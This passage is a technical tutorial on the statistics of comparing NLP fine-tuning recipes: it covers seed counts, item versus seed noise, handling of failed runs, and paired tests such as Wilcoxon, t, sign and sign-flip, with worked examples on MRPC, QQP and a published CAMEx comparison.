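The number of pairs needed also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues' published version includes Llama3.2-3B, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its scores varied less than RoBERTa-large's on MRPC and more on QQP. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points on MRPC would take about 25 pairs, and detecting 0.1 points on QQP would take 17. Jordan measured a standard deviation of 2.24 points for BERT-large on MRPC, so detecting a half-point gain there would take more than 300 pairs. Failed runs could make that figure unreliable, because the differences would no longer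 be close to normal.

Larger models can be noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with LoRA, changing only the seed, and found a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. By the paper's calculation, an unpaired comparison with 90% power would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect the paper's largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation, so these numbers are rough.

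Sixty pairs of runs are practical on MRPC because it has about one hundredth of QQP's training data. If runs on both datasets make the same number of passes through the data, the 120 runs on MRPC process about as many examples as 1.2 runs on QQP. A researcher with enough compute for one pair of runs on QQP therefore has enough for 60 pairs on MRPC. Ten pairs on QQP take much more compute, but can detect a gain one fifth the size.

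The eight differences in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, about half the 1.33 expected from uncorrelated runs. If 0.65 were the true value, the researcher would need about 28 pairs to detect a gain of 0.37 points. But with only eight differences, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.33 points, so she can't assume that her setup is less noisy than usual.

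She also shouldn't plan around the 0.37 points she observed, because that estimate is noisy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before looking at the final results. If a gain below one point would not justify the extra cost of the new recipe, she can plan for 17 pairs on MRPC and accept that she will often miss smaller gains.

### Adding seeds after a first look

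Running more seeds can reveal a difference that a small sample missed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide for reinforcement learning, compares two versions of an algorithm with an unpaired t-test. The difference was not significant with five seeds per version, but it was with ten (p = 0.0037).

However, a researcher who adds seeds only when the first result is not significant raises her chance of a false alarm. Suppose she tests six pairs at the 0.05 level and, if the result is not significant, runs six more and tests all twelve. If the change does nothing, the first test has a 3.1% chance of a false alarm and the second, on its own, a 4.2% chance. Together they can produce a false alarm in up to 7% of experiments, and adding more seeds and testing again would raise the rate further.

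The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds in advance. Another is to treat the first batch as a pilot and test the new seeds separately. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) did this with simulated agents whose networks copied the wiring of an animal's brain. One type of control network outperformed the copied wiring in one environment in the first ten seeds. The study fixed its rules for judging a replication before running the next ten. The copied wiring was slightly ahead in the new seeds, by 0.031 (interval −0.068 to 0.152), and the paper reports that the control's lead did not replicate.

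## Whether the validation set is large enough

With 60 pairs of runs on MRPC, a researcher has a good chance of detecting a half-point gain, but only on the 408 validation items that all the runs share. Running more seeds would help her estimate the gain on those items more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the recipes would compare on other items.

Suppose the two recipes disagree on the same 16 items in every seed, with the variant right on 11 and the baseline right on 5. On the other 392 items they do equally well, apart from a little seed noise. Each seed then shows a gain of about six items, or 1.5 points. If the variant wins on all eight seeds, the signed-rank p-value is 0.008, and more seeds would lower it further. But the gain depends on only 16 sentence pairs. If such pairs were equally likely to favour either recipe, a split at least this uneven would occur 21% of the time. The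 researcher therefore has strong evidence that the variant scores higher on this set, but only weak evidence that it would do so on another.

### Three sources of error in a measured gain

For item i and seed s, let d_is be the variant's result minus the baseline's, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Then

d_is = μ + a_s + b_i + e_is,

where

- μ is the mean gain over all possible seeds and items,
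- a_s is the amount by which seed s raises or lowers the gain on items in general,
- b_i is the amount by which the expected gain on item i differs from μ, and
- e_is is the residual, the luck of one seed on one item, such as a borderline pair that happens to come out right.

The measured gain is the average of d_is over S seeds and N items. It contains S seed terms, N item terms and SN residuals, so its squared standard error is

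σ²_seed/S + σ²_item/N + σ²_residual/(SN).

The middle term doesn't contain S, so running more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty it contributes. In the example with 16 decisive items, σ_item is about 0.2, so that uncertainty is 0.2/√408 = 0.0099, or 1.0 point.

A test across seeds uses the spread of the paired differences, which all come from the same items, so it reflects the first and third terms but not the middle one. The table uses σ_item = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.33 points for a paired difference, the value implied by Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scores.

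| Pairs of runs | Standard error from seeds and residuals | Standard error from items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 points | 0.99 points | 1.66 points |
| 8 | 0.47 points | 0.99 points | 1.10 points |
| 60 | 0.17 points | 0.99 points | 1.00 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points | 0.99 points | 0.99 points |

McNemar's test on one pair of models has the opposite gap, since it allows for other items but not for other seeds.

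| Analysis | Seed term | Item term | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test across seeds | included | left out | included |
| McNemar's test on one pair of models | left out | included | included |
| Item-level test on scores averaged over seeds | left out | included | included |
| Resampling seeds and items together | included | included | included |

If the change has no effect, each item has the same chance of a right answer under both recipes, so σ_item is zero. A test across seeds is therefore still valid for checking whether the change has any effect. It is misleading when the change helps with some items and hurts with others, because the balance could differ in another sample of items.

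### Performance on this set or on new pairs

Leaving out the item term is harmless if the claim is only about the fixed set. For example, someone checking that a rewritten training script still reaches the old validation score only cares about the items in that set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where a learner only needs to get those questions right.

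Most papers that report a gain on MRPC do so as evidence that a method is better at recognising paraphrases, and for that claim the 408 items are a sample. Even the full formula covers only new pairs collected in the same way, not paraphrases in, say, medical records.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test suite for models that process images and text, reports three runs of one model with different seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, but *VANTAGE-Bench* warns against using it to compare models because the runs share the same items. A small spread was also to be expected, because the seeds affected only how the model generated its answers, and the model was set to always pick the most likely next word.

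### Estimating the item term

The researcher can estimate σ_item from the answers she already has. Let p be the baseline's chance of getting a particular item right with a random seed, and q the variant's. A baseline run and a variant run with different seeds disagree on that item with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same recipe disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average leaves

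p² + q² − 2pq = (q − p)².

Averaged over all the items, (q − p)² equals σ²_item + μ². So she can estimate the item variance by taking the disagreement between recipes, subtracting the disagreement within them, and then subtracting the square of the mean gain, which is usually tiny. With eight runs of each recipe, she can average over 56 pairs of runs from different recipes with different seeds, and 56 pairs from the same recipe.

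The last three columns of this table show the smallest gain the researcher could detect with 80% power if she had unlimited seeds. This gain is about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error from items.

| Extra disagreement between recipes | σ_item | MRPC, 408 items | MRPC, 1,725 items | QQP, 40,430 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of items | 0.07 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.10 points |
| 1% of items | 0.10 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.14 points |
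| 4% of items | 0.20 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.28 points |

A σ_item of 0.2 is probably high for a small change to a fine-tuning recipe. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT-base with BERT-large on MNLI, a three-class sentence-pair task. The larger model did better on 7% of the items and worse on 4.5%, so the two disagreed on 11.5%. Two models of the same size disagreed on about 8.5% if only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and on slightly over 10% if their pretraining seeds differed too. The difference in size therefore adds disagreement on between 1% and 3% of items, which puts σ_item at roughly 0.1 to 0.17. These figures are rough, but they come from a switch to a much larger model, which raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and a new learning-rate schedule would probably change less.

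### How small a gain one pair of models can show

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues asked whether commonly used test sets were large enough to detect the gains researchers were claiming. They used McNemar's test to compare two trained models on the same items, so their results cover item noise but not seed noise. They said that papers reported too little about training variance for them to include it.

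The power of McNemar's test depends on the number of items, the true difference in accuracy and the share of items on which the models disagree. To estimate that share, Card and colleagues obtained the GLUE test predictions of ten strong models and fitted a regression to the agreement between each pair. The fitted equation was

agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy of the two) − 0.47 × (difference in accuracy).

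Two models near 92% accuracy on MRPC are predicted to disagree on 5% to 6% of items. The minimum detectable effect for each task, calculated from such predictions, can be compared with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result. On MRPC's 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points and the average claimed gain was 0.63 points. On QQP's 390,965 test items, the figures were 0.11 and 0.36 points. A true gain of 0.63 points on MRPC would have reached significance only about one time in five.

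Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of 57 claimed improvements across all the GLUE tasks that use accuracy had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on the test set. They suggested that researchers consider enlarging MRPC's test set or no longer using MRPC to compare models.

Most comparisons of fine-tuning recipes use the validation sets, which are much smaller than the test sets. The minimum detectable effect is proportional to 1/√N, so it rises from 1.62 points to 1.62 × √(1,725/408), or about 3.3 points, on MRPC, and from 0.11 to 0.34 points on QQP. These figures assume that the models disagree on about 6% of items, which may be too many for two similar recipes. Zhou and colleagues found about 4% disagreement between two QQP runs that differed only in their seed. At 4%, the minimum detectable effect on QQP is 2.8 × √(0.04/40,430), or 0.28 points.

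| Data | Items | Discordant items | Minimum detectable effect | The same in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC test set | 1,725 | about 6% | 1.62 points | 28 |
| MRPC validation set | 408 | about 6% | 3.3 points | 14 |
| QQP test set | 390,965 | about 6% | 0.11 points | 430 |
| QQP validation set | 40,430 | about 6% | 0.34 points | 138 |
| QQP validation set | 40,430 | 4% | 0.28 points | 113 |

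A researcher would need about 19,000 items to detect a gain of half a point between two models that disagree on 6% of items. MRPC has only 5,801, including the training set.

### A worked example with 33 discordant items

Suppose a baseline model and a variant disagree on 33 of MRPC's 408 validation items, or 8%. In the exact McNemar's test, a split of 22 to 11 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.080, and a split of 23 to 10 gives 0.035. To reach significance at the 0.05 level, the variant must therefore be right on at least 23 of the 33, a lead of 13 items and an observed accuracy gain of 3.2 points.

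The variant would have to be right on about three-quarters of the discordant items to have an 80% chance of reaching 23. Its true advantage would then be about 16 items, or 4 points. This is more than the 3.3 points in the table because these models disagree on more items and the exact test is slightly stricter.

If the true gain is 0.37 points, or 1.5 items, each discordant item has a 52.3% chance of favouring the variant. The variant wins at least 23 discordant items 3.2% of the time, and the baseline does so 0.9% of the time. Only about 4% of such experiments would be significant, barely more than the 3.5% expected if the models were equally good.

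Each significant result would also show a difference of at least 3.2 points, nearly nine times the true gain, and about one in five would show a loss. Statisticians call the exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. Both become more common as power falls, because a small sample can reach significance only when chance moves the measured difference far from the true one.

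The exaggeration in significant results shrinks quickly as the validation set grows. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, one model is truly 2 points better than another and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, the power is about 25%, and the average significant result overstates the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

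Tests across seeds can exaggerate gains in the same way. With eight pairs on MRPC, a test has about 12% power to detect a half-point gain, so a significant result will usually overstate a gain of that size. If researchers publish only their significant results, the published gains will be too large on average even if every calculation is correct.

### How the sources of noise compare

Much of the apparent seed noise on a small test set is the residual term. Jordan found that different training runs made nearly independent errors on a standard image-classification test set. Of 60,000 classifiers trained with different seeds, for example, 36.2% got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If these results were independent, 22.0% would have got both right, and 21.8% did. High scores came mostly from chance on borderline images. Among the fully trained classifiers, the one that scored best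 on half of the test set was no better than average on the other half.

The size of the residual term depends on the model. In Jordan's MRPC experiments, it made up about 93% of the variance between runs for BERT-base but only about 14% for BERT-large.

RoBERTa-large seems to behave like BERT-base on MRPC. In Zhou and colleagues' published results, two runs disagreed on 7.11% of the validation items. If each run were equally likely to be right on those items, independently of the others, the standard deviation of one run's accuracy would be √(0.0711/(2 × 408)), or 0.93 points, and they measured 0.94. Ten runs aren't enough to be sure, but the match suggests that few of these runs were better or worse than the others in general.

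For a stable model, more test items reduce two of the three terms in the formula. The researcher can get more items by scoring her models on the 1,725 MRPC test pairs, whose labels are in the original release. If the noise is nearly all residual, the standard deviation of a paired difference falls from 1.33 to about 0.65 points. Detecting a half-point gain on that fixed set then takes about 16 pairs of runs instead of 60, and the item term also falls by half. With BERT-large, the larger test set would reduce item noise but do little to reduce the differences between runs.

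Few studies yet measure both item noise and training noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports both for scores on 1,000 Greek questions. Item noise is ±3.4 points, and training noise, measured as the standard deviation between three seeds, is 4.4 points. The ±3.4 is about the 95% margin of error for 1,000 items, so the standard error from items is probably about 1.7 points. Training noise would then be two and a half times as large, but nearly all of it comes from one run, which scored 68.7 when the other two scored about 76.

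*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reaches a similar result with models of Latin text. The standard deviations over three training seeds ranged from 0.013 to 0.029, on scores between 0 and 1. The 95% intervals for item noise extended 0.01 to 0.03 on either side of the score. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so training noise was closer to twice the item noise, although the paper describes the two as comparable.

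Both studies measured the noise in a single model's score. Comparing two models on the same items reduces item noise further, because the difficulty of the items largely cancels out. Wang measured the remaining item noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from variation in a model's answers to the same question. In a comparison of two training runs on a set of programming tasks, the standard error from items was about one sixth of the standard error from that variation. The variation came mainly from models generating a different answer each time, so these ratios may not hold for variation between training seeds.

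Training noise may be larger than item noise for a single run, but it shrinks as the researcher adds seeds, and item noise does not. If one pair of runs has twice as much training noise as item noise, the two are equal after four pairs, and item noise is larger from the fifth on. If it has six times as much, they are equal after 36 pairs.

### Resampling seeds and items together

*The MultiBERTs* introduced a method that covers all three terms, the Multi-Bootstrap, which redraws the seeds as well as the items. For the researcher's eight pairs of runs on MRPC, it works like this:

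1. Make a table with 408 rows for the items and eight columns for the seeds. Each cell holds the variant's result minus the baseline's, which is +1, 0 or −1.
2. Draw 408 rows and eight columns at random, with replacement.
3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross, counting repeats.
4. Do this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages estimates the total standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

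She should draw whole rows and columns, because drawing the 3,264 cells separately would treat them as independent and make the standard error far too small. On QQP, she should draw groups of linked question pairs instead of single rows.

*The MultiBERTs* compares two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test built on 60 occupations. The comparison shows what happens when an analysis covers only one source of noise. Measured bias was 0.064 lower with one method than with the other. The p-value is one-sided because it is the share of resamples in which the difference falls on the other side of zero.

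| What the bootstrap redraws | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| seeds only | 0.005 |
| occupations only | 0.053 |
| both | 0.132 |

With the occupations held fixed, the difference looks convincing. Once the analysis allows for other occupations too, it could easily be chance.

The proof behind the method assumes large numbers of both seeds and items, but there are only eight seeds. Redrawing eight seeds makes the seed part of the standard error about 6% too small. In the other direction, the method counts the residual term roughly three times, because each cell's weight in a resample is the number of times its row was drawn multiplied by the number of times its column was drawn, and this product has a variance of about 3. For a stable model with few seeds, this makes the interval wider than necessary.

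The Multi-Bootstrap can also handle F1, which has no score for single items. The researcher recalculates F1 for each drawn run on the drawn items and averages over the runs. The proof covers only averages such as accuracy, and the paper's claim that the method works for many other metrics is a conjecture.

### Combining two standard errors

A simpler approach is to calculate two standard errors from the same table. For the first, she averages each column and divides the standard deviation of the eight averages by √8. For the second, she averages each row and divides the standard deviation of the 408 averages by √408. The square root of the sum of their squares is a slightly cautious estimate of the total standard error, because it counts the residual term twice.

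In the running example, the eight MRPC differences show a gain of 0.37 points with a standard error of 0.23 from variation between runs, which is already weak evidence. If the standard error from the choice of validation items were 1.0 point, the total standard error would be about 1.03 points, nearly three times the observed gain.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares language models, each trained with three seeds, on 1,000 items. It reports two intervals for each difference, one treating the trained models as fixed and the other treating the items as fixed, and does not interpret the difference if both intervals include zero. A difference may still be unreliable when both intervals exclude zero, because each leaves out one source of noise. For example, a gain that is 2.2 standard errors from zero by each measure is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero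 when the two sources of noise are combined.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the terms of the formula directly. It is a regression that treats some effects, here those of the seeds and the items, as random draws from a larger population. In R, lme4 fits the equation for d_is with the call `lmer(d ~ 1 + (1 | seed) + (1 | item))`. The intercept is the mean gain, and the output lists the variances for seeds, items and the residual. From these variances, the researcher can work out whether her next experiment needs more seeds or more items.

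The values of d_is are only −1, 0 and +1, so they are far from normally distributed, but this matters little for the mean gain when there are thousands of cells. The bigger concern is that eight seeds give only a rough estimate of the seed variance. A small-sample correction, such as the one in the add-on package lmerTest, widens the interval to allow for this.

A logistic version uses the right and wrong answers instead of the differences. It needs one term that lets the effect of the recipe vary across items and another that lets it vary across seeds. A model that only lets item difficulty vary treats the effect as equal for all items on the log-odds scale, and so leaves out most of the item noise in the gain.

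Card and colleagues used models of this kind for human ratings of generated text, with raters in place of seeds. In their simulations, the difference between the two systems varied across both raters and items. With three raters and 100 items, the most common design they found, only large differences were detectable when ratings varied as much as in most of the data sets they examined.

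## Failed runs, lopsided differences and other tests for paired runs

The power calculations for MRPC assumed that paired differences are normally distributed, which is far from true when some runs fail. A failed run does about as well as always predicting the more common label, getting about 279 of MRPC's 408 validation items right, while a successful run gets about 367. If the baseline fails with one seed and the variant doesn't, that pair shows a gain of almost 90 items, though the other pairs may differ by only a few.

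### Why runs fail on small training sets

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined failed runs of BERT-large in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. The training loss had hardly changed, so these models hadn't learned even their training examples. The gradients, which determine how much training changes each weight, had almost vanished in the lower layers. Earlier researchers had attributed these failures to the model forgetting its pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues found that the failed models did forget, but mostly in the top ten or so of the 24 layers, and concluded that the failure caused the forgetting.

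One cause was a change to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the original algorithm corrects for this. BERT's released code left the correction out, and several popular libraries copied it. With the usual settings, the correction multiplies the step size at step t by

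√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

At step 10 the correction factor is 0.15, so the uncorrected steps are about 6.5 times as large as they should be. Three passes through MRPC in batches of 16 take 690 steps, and even the last is 1.4 times as large as it should be. On QQP, three passes take about 68,000 steps, and the excess drops below 1% by around step 4,000.

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* compared the two versions of Adam over 50 seeds on four small tasks, including MRPC. Many runs failed without the correction, and restoring it greatly reduced the spread in scores. On RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, 48% of the uncorrected runs scored below 55%, close to guessing.

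A small training set is a problem mainly because it leads to few training steps. When Mosbach and colleagues cut MRPC to 1,000 training pairs and trained for three passes, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 pairs for as many steps as the full data set would take, none of the 25 runs failed. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* found a similar effect on QQP with 1,000 training pairs, where the standard deviation was 2.7 points after three passes and 0.8 after longer training.

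Mosbach and colleagues addressed this by restoring the correction and making 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds on MRPC, the mean F1 rose from 84.0 to 90.3 and the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 0.8. The best run improved only from 91.2 to 91.7, so most of the gain in the mean came from getting rid of bad runs.

Runs can still fail with the corrected algorithm if the learning rate is too high. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) deliberately raised it for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on three small GLUE tasks, including MRPC, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. A variant that changes the learning rate or the number of steps may therefore change how often runs fail, as well as how well the successful ones perform.

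### When the mean and the median disagree

Suppose the researcher runs ten pairs on MRPC. The baseline fails in two pairs and the variant in none, but the variant scores slightly lower in the other eight.

| Pair | Baseline, correct answers | Variant, correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 367 | −3 |
| 2 | 366 | 365 | −1 |
| 3 | 279 (failed) | 367 | +88 |
| 4 | 372 | 366 | −6 |
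| 5 | 369 | 367 | −2 |
| 6 | 371 | 364 | −7 |
| 7 | 368 | 364 | −4 |
| 8 | 279 (failed) | 364 | +85 |
| 9 | 373 | 365 | −8 |
| 10 | 370 | 365 | −5 |

The mean difference is +13.7 items, a gain of 3.4 points. The median is −3.5 items, a loss of 0.9 points, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is −3 items. In the signed-rank test, the two large gains get ranks 9 and 10, so W+ = 19 and W− = 36. The larger W− favours the baseline, but the two-sided p-value is 0.43.

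These results are all correct. Someone who will train the model once and use whatever comes out should care about the mean, because a failed run would leave them with a bad model. If they can spot a failed run and start again, they should care more about the eight ordinary pairs, where the baseline is better.

*deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) repeats an example from an earlier paper, which compared Adam with another algorithm, RMSprop, over thousands of runs of a model that labels parts of speech. Adam had the higher mean accuracy, 92.2% against 91.9%, but RMSprop had the higher median, 93.5% against 93.2%. Both algorithms' worst runs scored below 18%.

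A few unusually good runs can have the same effect. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs with random rewards raised a model's accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, from 13.5%. The best run reached 80% and accounts for more than 90% of the total gain. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

### What a significant result means when runs can fail

Failed runs don't invalidate the signed-rank test, because two identical recipes are equally likely to fail. Their differences form a large cluster around zero and two smaller clusters of equal size near +90 and −90 items. This distribution is far from normal but still symmetric.

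Benavoli, Corani and colleagues warn in *Time for a Change* (2016) that the test is miscalibrated if the differences are not symmetric. They use a different null hypothesis, that the median difference is zero. This can be true of two different recipes even when their differences are lopsided, but two identical recipes can't produce lopsided differences.

A significant result is therefore evidence that the recipes differ, but not necessarily in mean accuracy. Suppose the baseline gets 369 items right in 90% of runs and fails in the rest, getting only 279, while the variant always gets 360. Both average 360, but the variant loses by 9 items in most pairs and wins by 81 in a few. With ten pairs, the signed-rank test significantly favours the baseline whenever no baseline run fails, which happens 35% of the time. With twenty pairs, the test significantly favours the baseline 68% of the time.

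The recipes really do differ, so these are not false alarms. The test detects whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive or negative. In this example, that average is positive only 19% of the time, even though the mean difference is zero.

### Leaving out failed runs

If the researcher drops the two pairs with failed runs from the ten-pair example, the variant scores below the baseline in all eight remaining pairs. The signed-rank p-value falls from 0.43 to 0.0078, and the apparent gain of 3.4 points becomes a loss of 1.1. Someone who likes the variant could keep the failures and report the mean, while someone who likes the baseline could drop them and report the p-value. The researcher therefore has to decide how to treat failed runs before she sees any scores.

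The rule must also treat both recipes alike. For example, she could drop a pair if either run scores below 75%. If the change does nothing, the remaining differences are still symmetric, so the test is still valid. A rule that dropped pairs only when the baseline run failed would break the symmetry.

A researcher should calculate the cut-off score for a failed run from her own labels. Mosbach and colleagues list an F1 of 0.75 for always predicting the more common label on MRPC, but on the standard validation set it is 0.81. With a cut-off of 0.75, a model that labels every pair a paraphrase would not count as failed. She could instead use the training loss, which has the advantage of not relying on validation scores. A model that has learned only how common each label is has a loss of about 0.63 on MRPC, while a successful run ends much lower.

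Dropping pairs with a failed run narrows the claim to cases where both runs succeed, and so does replacing failed runs with new seeds. A researcher should count the failures separately, since a lower failure rate may be the variant's main benefit. She can compare the failure rates with an exact McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one run failed. Two such pairs, both favouring the variant, give a p-value of 0.5, and significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six. If the baseline fails in 20% of runs and the variant never does, she would need about 30 pairs to expect six.

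It is usually better to prevent failures in the first place, by using the corrected Adam and enough training steps for both recipes.

### The t-test, the sign test and the sign-flip test

Three other common tests work on the same paired differences. All assume independent pairs, and none accounts for item noise. The table shows their results for the original eight MRPC pairs (+5, +2, −1, +3, 0, +4, +2, −3) and for the ten pairs with two failures.

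| Test | Assumption about the differences if the change does nothing | p-value, eight pairs | p-value, ten pairs with failures | Smallest p-value with five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | symmetric about zero | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.0625 |
| Paired t-test | normal with mean zero | 0.16 | 0.29 | no minimum |
| Sign test | gains and losses equally likely | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.0625 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | symmetric about zero | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

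The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. In the eight pairs, the mean difference is 1.5 items and the standard deviation is 2.67, so the standard error is 2.67/√8 = 0.94 and t = 1.59. With seven degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.16. The test also gives a confidence interval for the mean gain, which here runs from −0.7 to 3.7 items, or −0.18 to 0.91 points.

The sign test counts only wins and losses and ignores the sizes of the differences, so it works even when the differences are lopsided. The variant won five pairs and lost two, and seven fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 58 times in 128. The sign test has less power than the signed-rank test. When differences are normal, it needs about one and a half times as many pairs in large samples.

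The sign-flip test is a permutation test that makes the same assumptions as the signed-rank test but uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. In the eight pairs, the losses add up to 4 items. Of the 128 ways to assign signs to the seven nonzero differences, 12 give total losses of 4 items or fewer, so the two-sided p-value is 24/128 = 0.19.

Both of these tests share the signed-rank test's smallest attainable p-value, so switching to either doesn't help a researcher with five seeds.

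The failed runs raise the standard deviation in the t-test to 38 items, much larger than the mean gain of 13.7. In the sign-flip test, the total is as extreme as the observed one whenever the two big differences have the same sign, regardless of the signs of the other eight. That happens half the time, so the p-value is 0.50. The sign test comes closest to significance, but it favours the baseline.

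### Seven published scores per method

*CAMEx* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports individual scores for seven runs of each method, which few papers do. The method merges "experts", parallel parts of a network that specialise in different inputs. The table compares its best version, Ties-CA, with the closest competing method, Ties, on MRPC and SST-2, the GLUE task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

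| Run | SST-2, Ties-CA | SST-2, Ties | Difference | MRPC, Ties-CA | MRPC, Ties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.44 | 93.77 | +0.67 | 92.35 | 91.35 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 94.86 | 94.13 | +0.73 | 92.61 | 91.30 | +1.31 |
| 3 | 94.62 | 93.90 | +0.72 | 92.55 | 91.40 | +1.15 |
| 4 | 94.60 | 94.12 | +0.48 | 92.40 | 91.55 | +0.85 |
| 5 | 94.54 | 93.70 | +0.84 | 92.54 | 91.62 | +0.92 |
| 6 | 94.55 | 93.87 | +0.68 | 92.44 | 91.77 | +0.67 |
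| 7 | 94.37 | 94.03 | +0.34 | 92.33 | 91.43 | +0.90 |

The MRPC scores are probably F1. They can't be accuracies on the 408 validation pairs, because the only possible accuracies near the top of this range are 92.16, 92.40 and 92.65.

All 14 differences favour Ties-CA. With seven pairs per task, the signed-rank p-value for each task is 2/128 = 0.0156, the lowest possible. The t-tests give much smaller values. The last row of the next table compares Ties-CA with the plain model, without experts, on MNLI.

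| Comparison | Mean gain | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test | t-test in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, against Ties | 0.64 | 0.0156 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| MRPC, against Ties | 0.97 | 0.0156 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MNLI, against the plain model | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The paper's p-values match an unpaired t-test, which compares the two groups of seven scores without pairing them. This test has 12 degrees of freedom instead of the paired t-test's six, so the same value of t gives a smaller p-value. On MNLI, Nguyen and colleagues report a significant gain over the plain model, but the gain is not significant in either paired test.

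The paired tests are appropriate if runs with the same number share a seed. Otherwise, an unpaired test is appropriate. The rank-sum test, which is unpaired, gives p = 2/3,432 ≈ 0.0006 on both SST-2 and MRPC, because every Ties-CA score is higher than every Ties score.

If the runs do share seeds, the scores also provide rough estimates of the correlation between paired runs. These are 0.45 on SST-2, −0.11 on MRPC and −0.46 on MNLI. With seven pairs each, all three are compatible with no correlation, so they are no reason to expect shared seeds to reduce noise.

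The signed-rank and paired t-test results are far apart because the tests make different assumptions about the sizes of the differences. On SST-2, the differences range only from 0.34 to 0.84. If differences were normal with a mean of zero, many would be close to zero, and seven gains this similar would almost never occur, so their consistency lowers the t-test's p-value. The signed-rank test treats the sizes as fixed, so its p-value is just the probability that seven fair coin tosses all agree, which is one in 64.

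### For and against the t-test with few seeds

With five or fewer pairs, the t-test is the only one of the four tests that can reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05. It is also slightly more powerful than the signed-rank test when the differences are normal, and it tests the mean, which is what most papers report.

The two tests usually agree closely when some differences are positive and some negative. On the eight MRPC pairs, they gave p-values of 0.16 and 0.17. In one of da Costa and Modenesi's comparisons over ten seeds, the corrected p-values were 0.082 for the t-test and 0.070 for the signed-rank test. The large gaps appear when every difference has the same sign.

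The main argument against the t-test is that five or seven differences are too few to check for normality. *How Many Random Seeds?* warns that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. As an extreme example, suppose a change does nothing and each difference is equally likely to be about +2 or about −2 items. All five differences would have the same sign in one experiment out of 16, or about 6%. Because their sizes are nearly equal, the t-test could return a p-value of 0.001 or less each time this happens, when a p-value that low should occur in only 0.1% of experiments.

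Real differences are rarely that uniform, but very small t-test p-values depend on the far tail of a distribution the researcher has barely sampled. The CAMEx result on SST-2 is good evidence that the methods differ, but seven pairs are too few to establish odds of one in 16,000. The MRPC result also depends on unusually low noise. Its standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.17, compared with nearly a full point of accuracy for RoBERTa-large in Zhou and colleagues' study, although that study used a different model and probably a different metric.

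A failed run causes the opposite problem. If the first Ties run on MRPC had failed with an F1 of 81.2, the first difference would have been 11.15 instead of 1.00. The mean gain would have more than doubled, but the t-test p-value would have risen from 0.000018 to 0.15, because the standard deviation would have grown by a larger factor. The signed-rank p-value would have stayed at 0.0156.

For stable models with five or fewer pairs, the t-test is a reasonable choice if running more seeds isn't feasible, but a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. With six or more pairs, the signed-rank test is safer, and the sign-flip test is a good alternative if the claim is about the mean.

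### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using significance tests altogether, because a p-value is not the probability that one method is better. One of the paper's co-authors is Demšar, who had recommended the Wilcoxon test ten years earlier. They propose a Bayesian version that does give such a probability. It works as follows:

1. Choose a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. They suggest 1 point either way for classifiers.
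2. Add one imaginary difference of zero to the data, with half the weight of a real one. This is the prior.
3. Give all the differences random weights that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.
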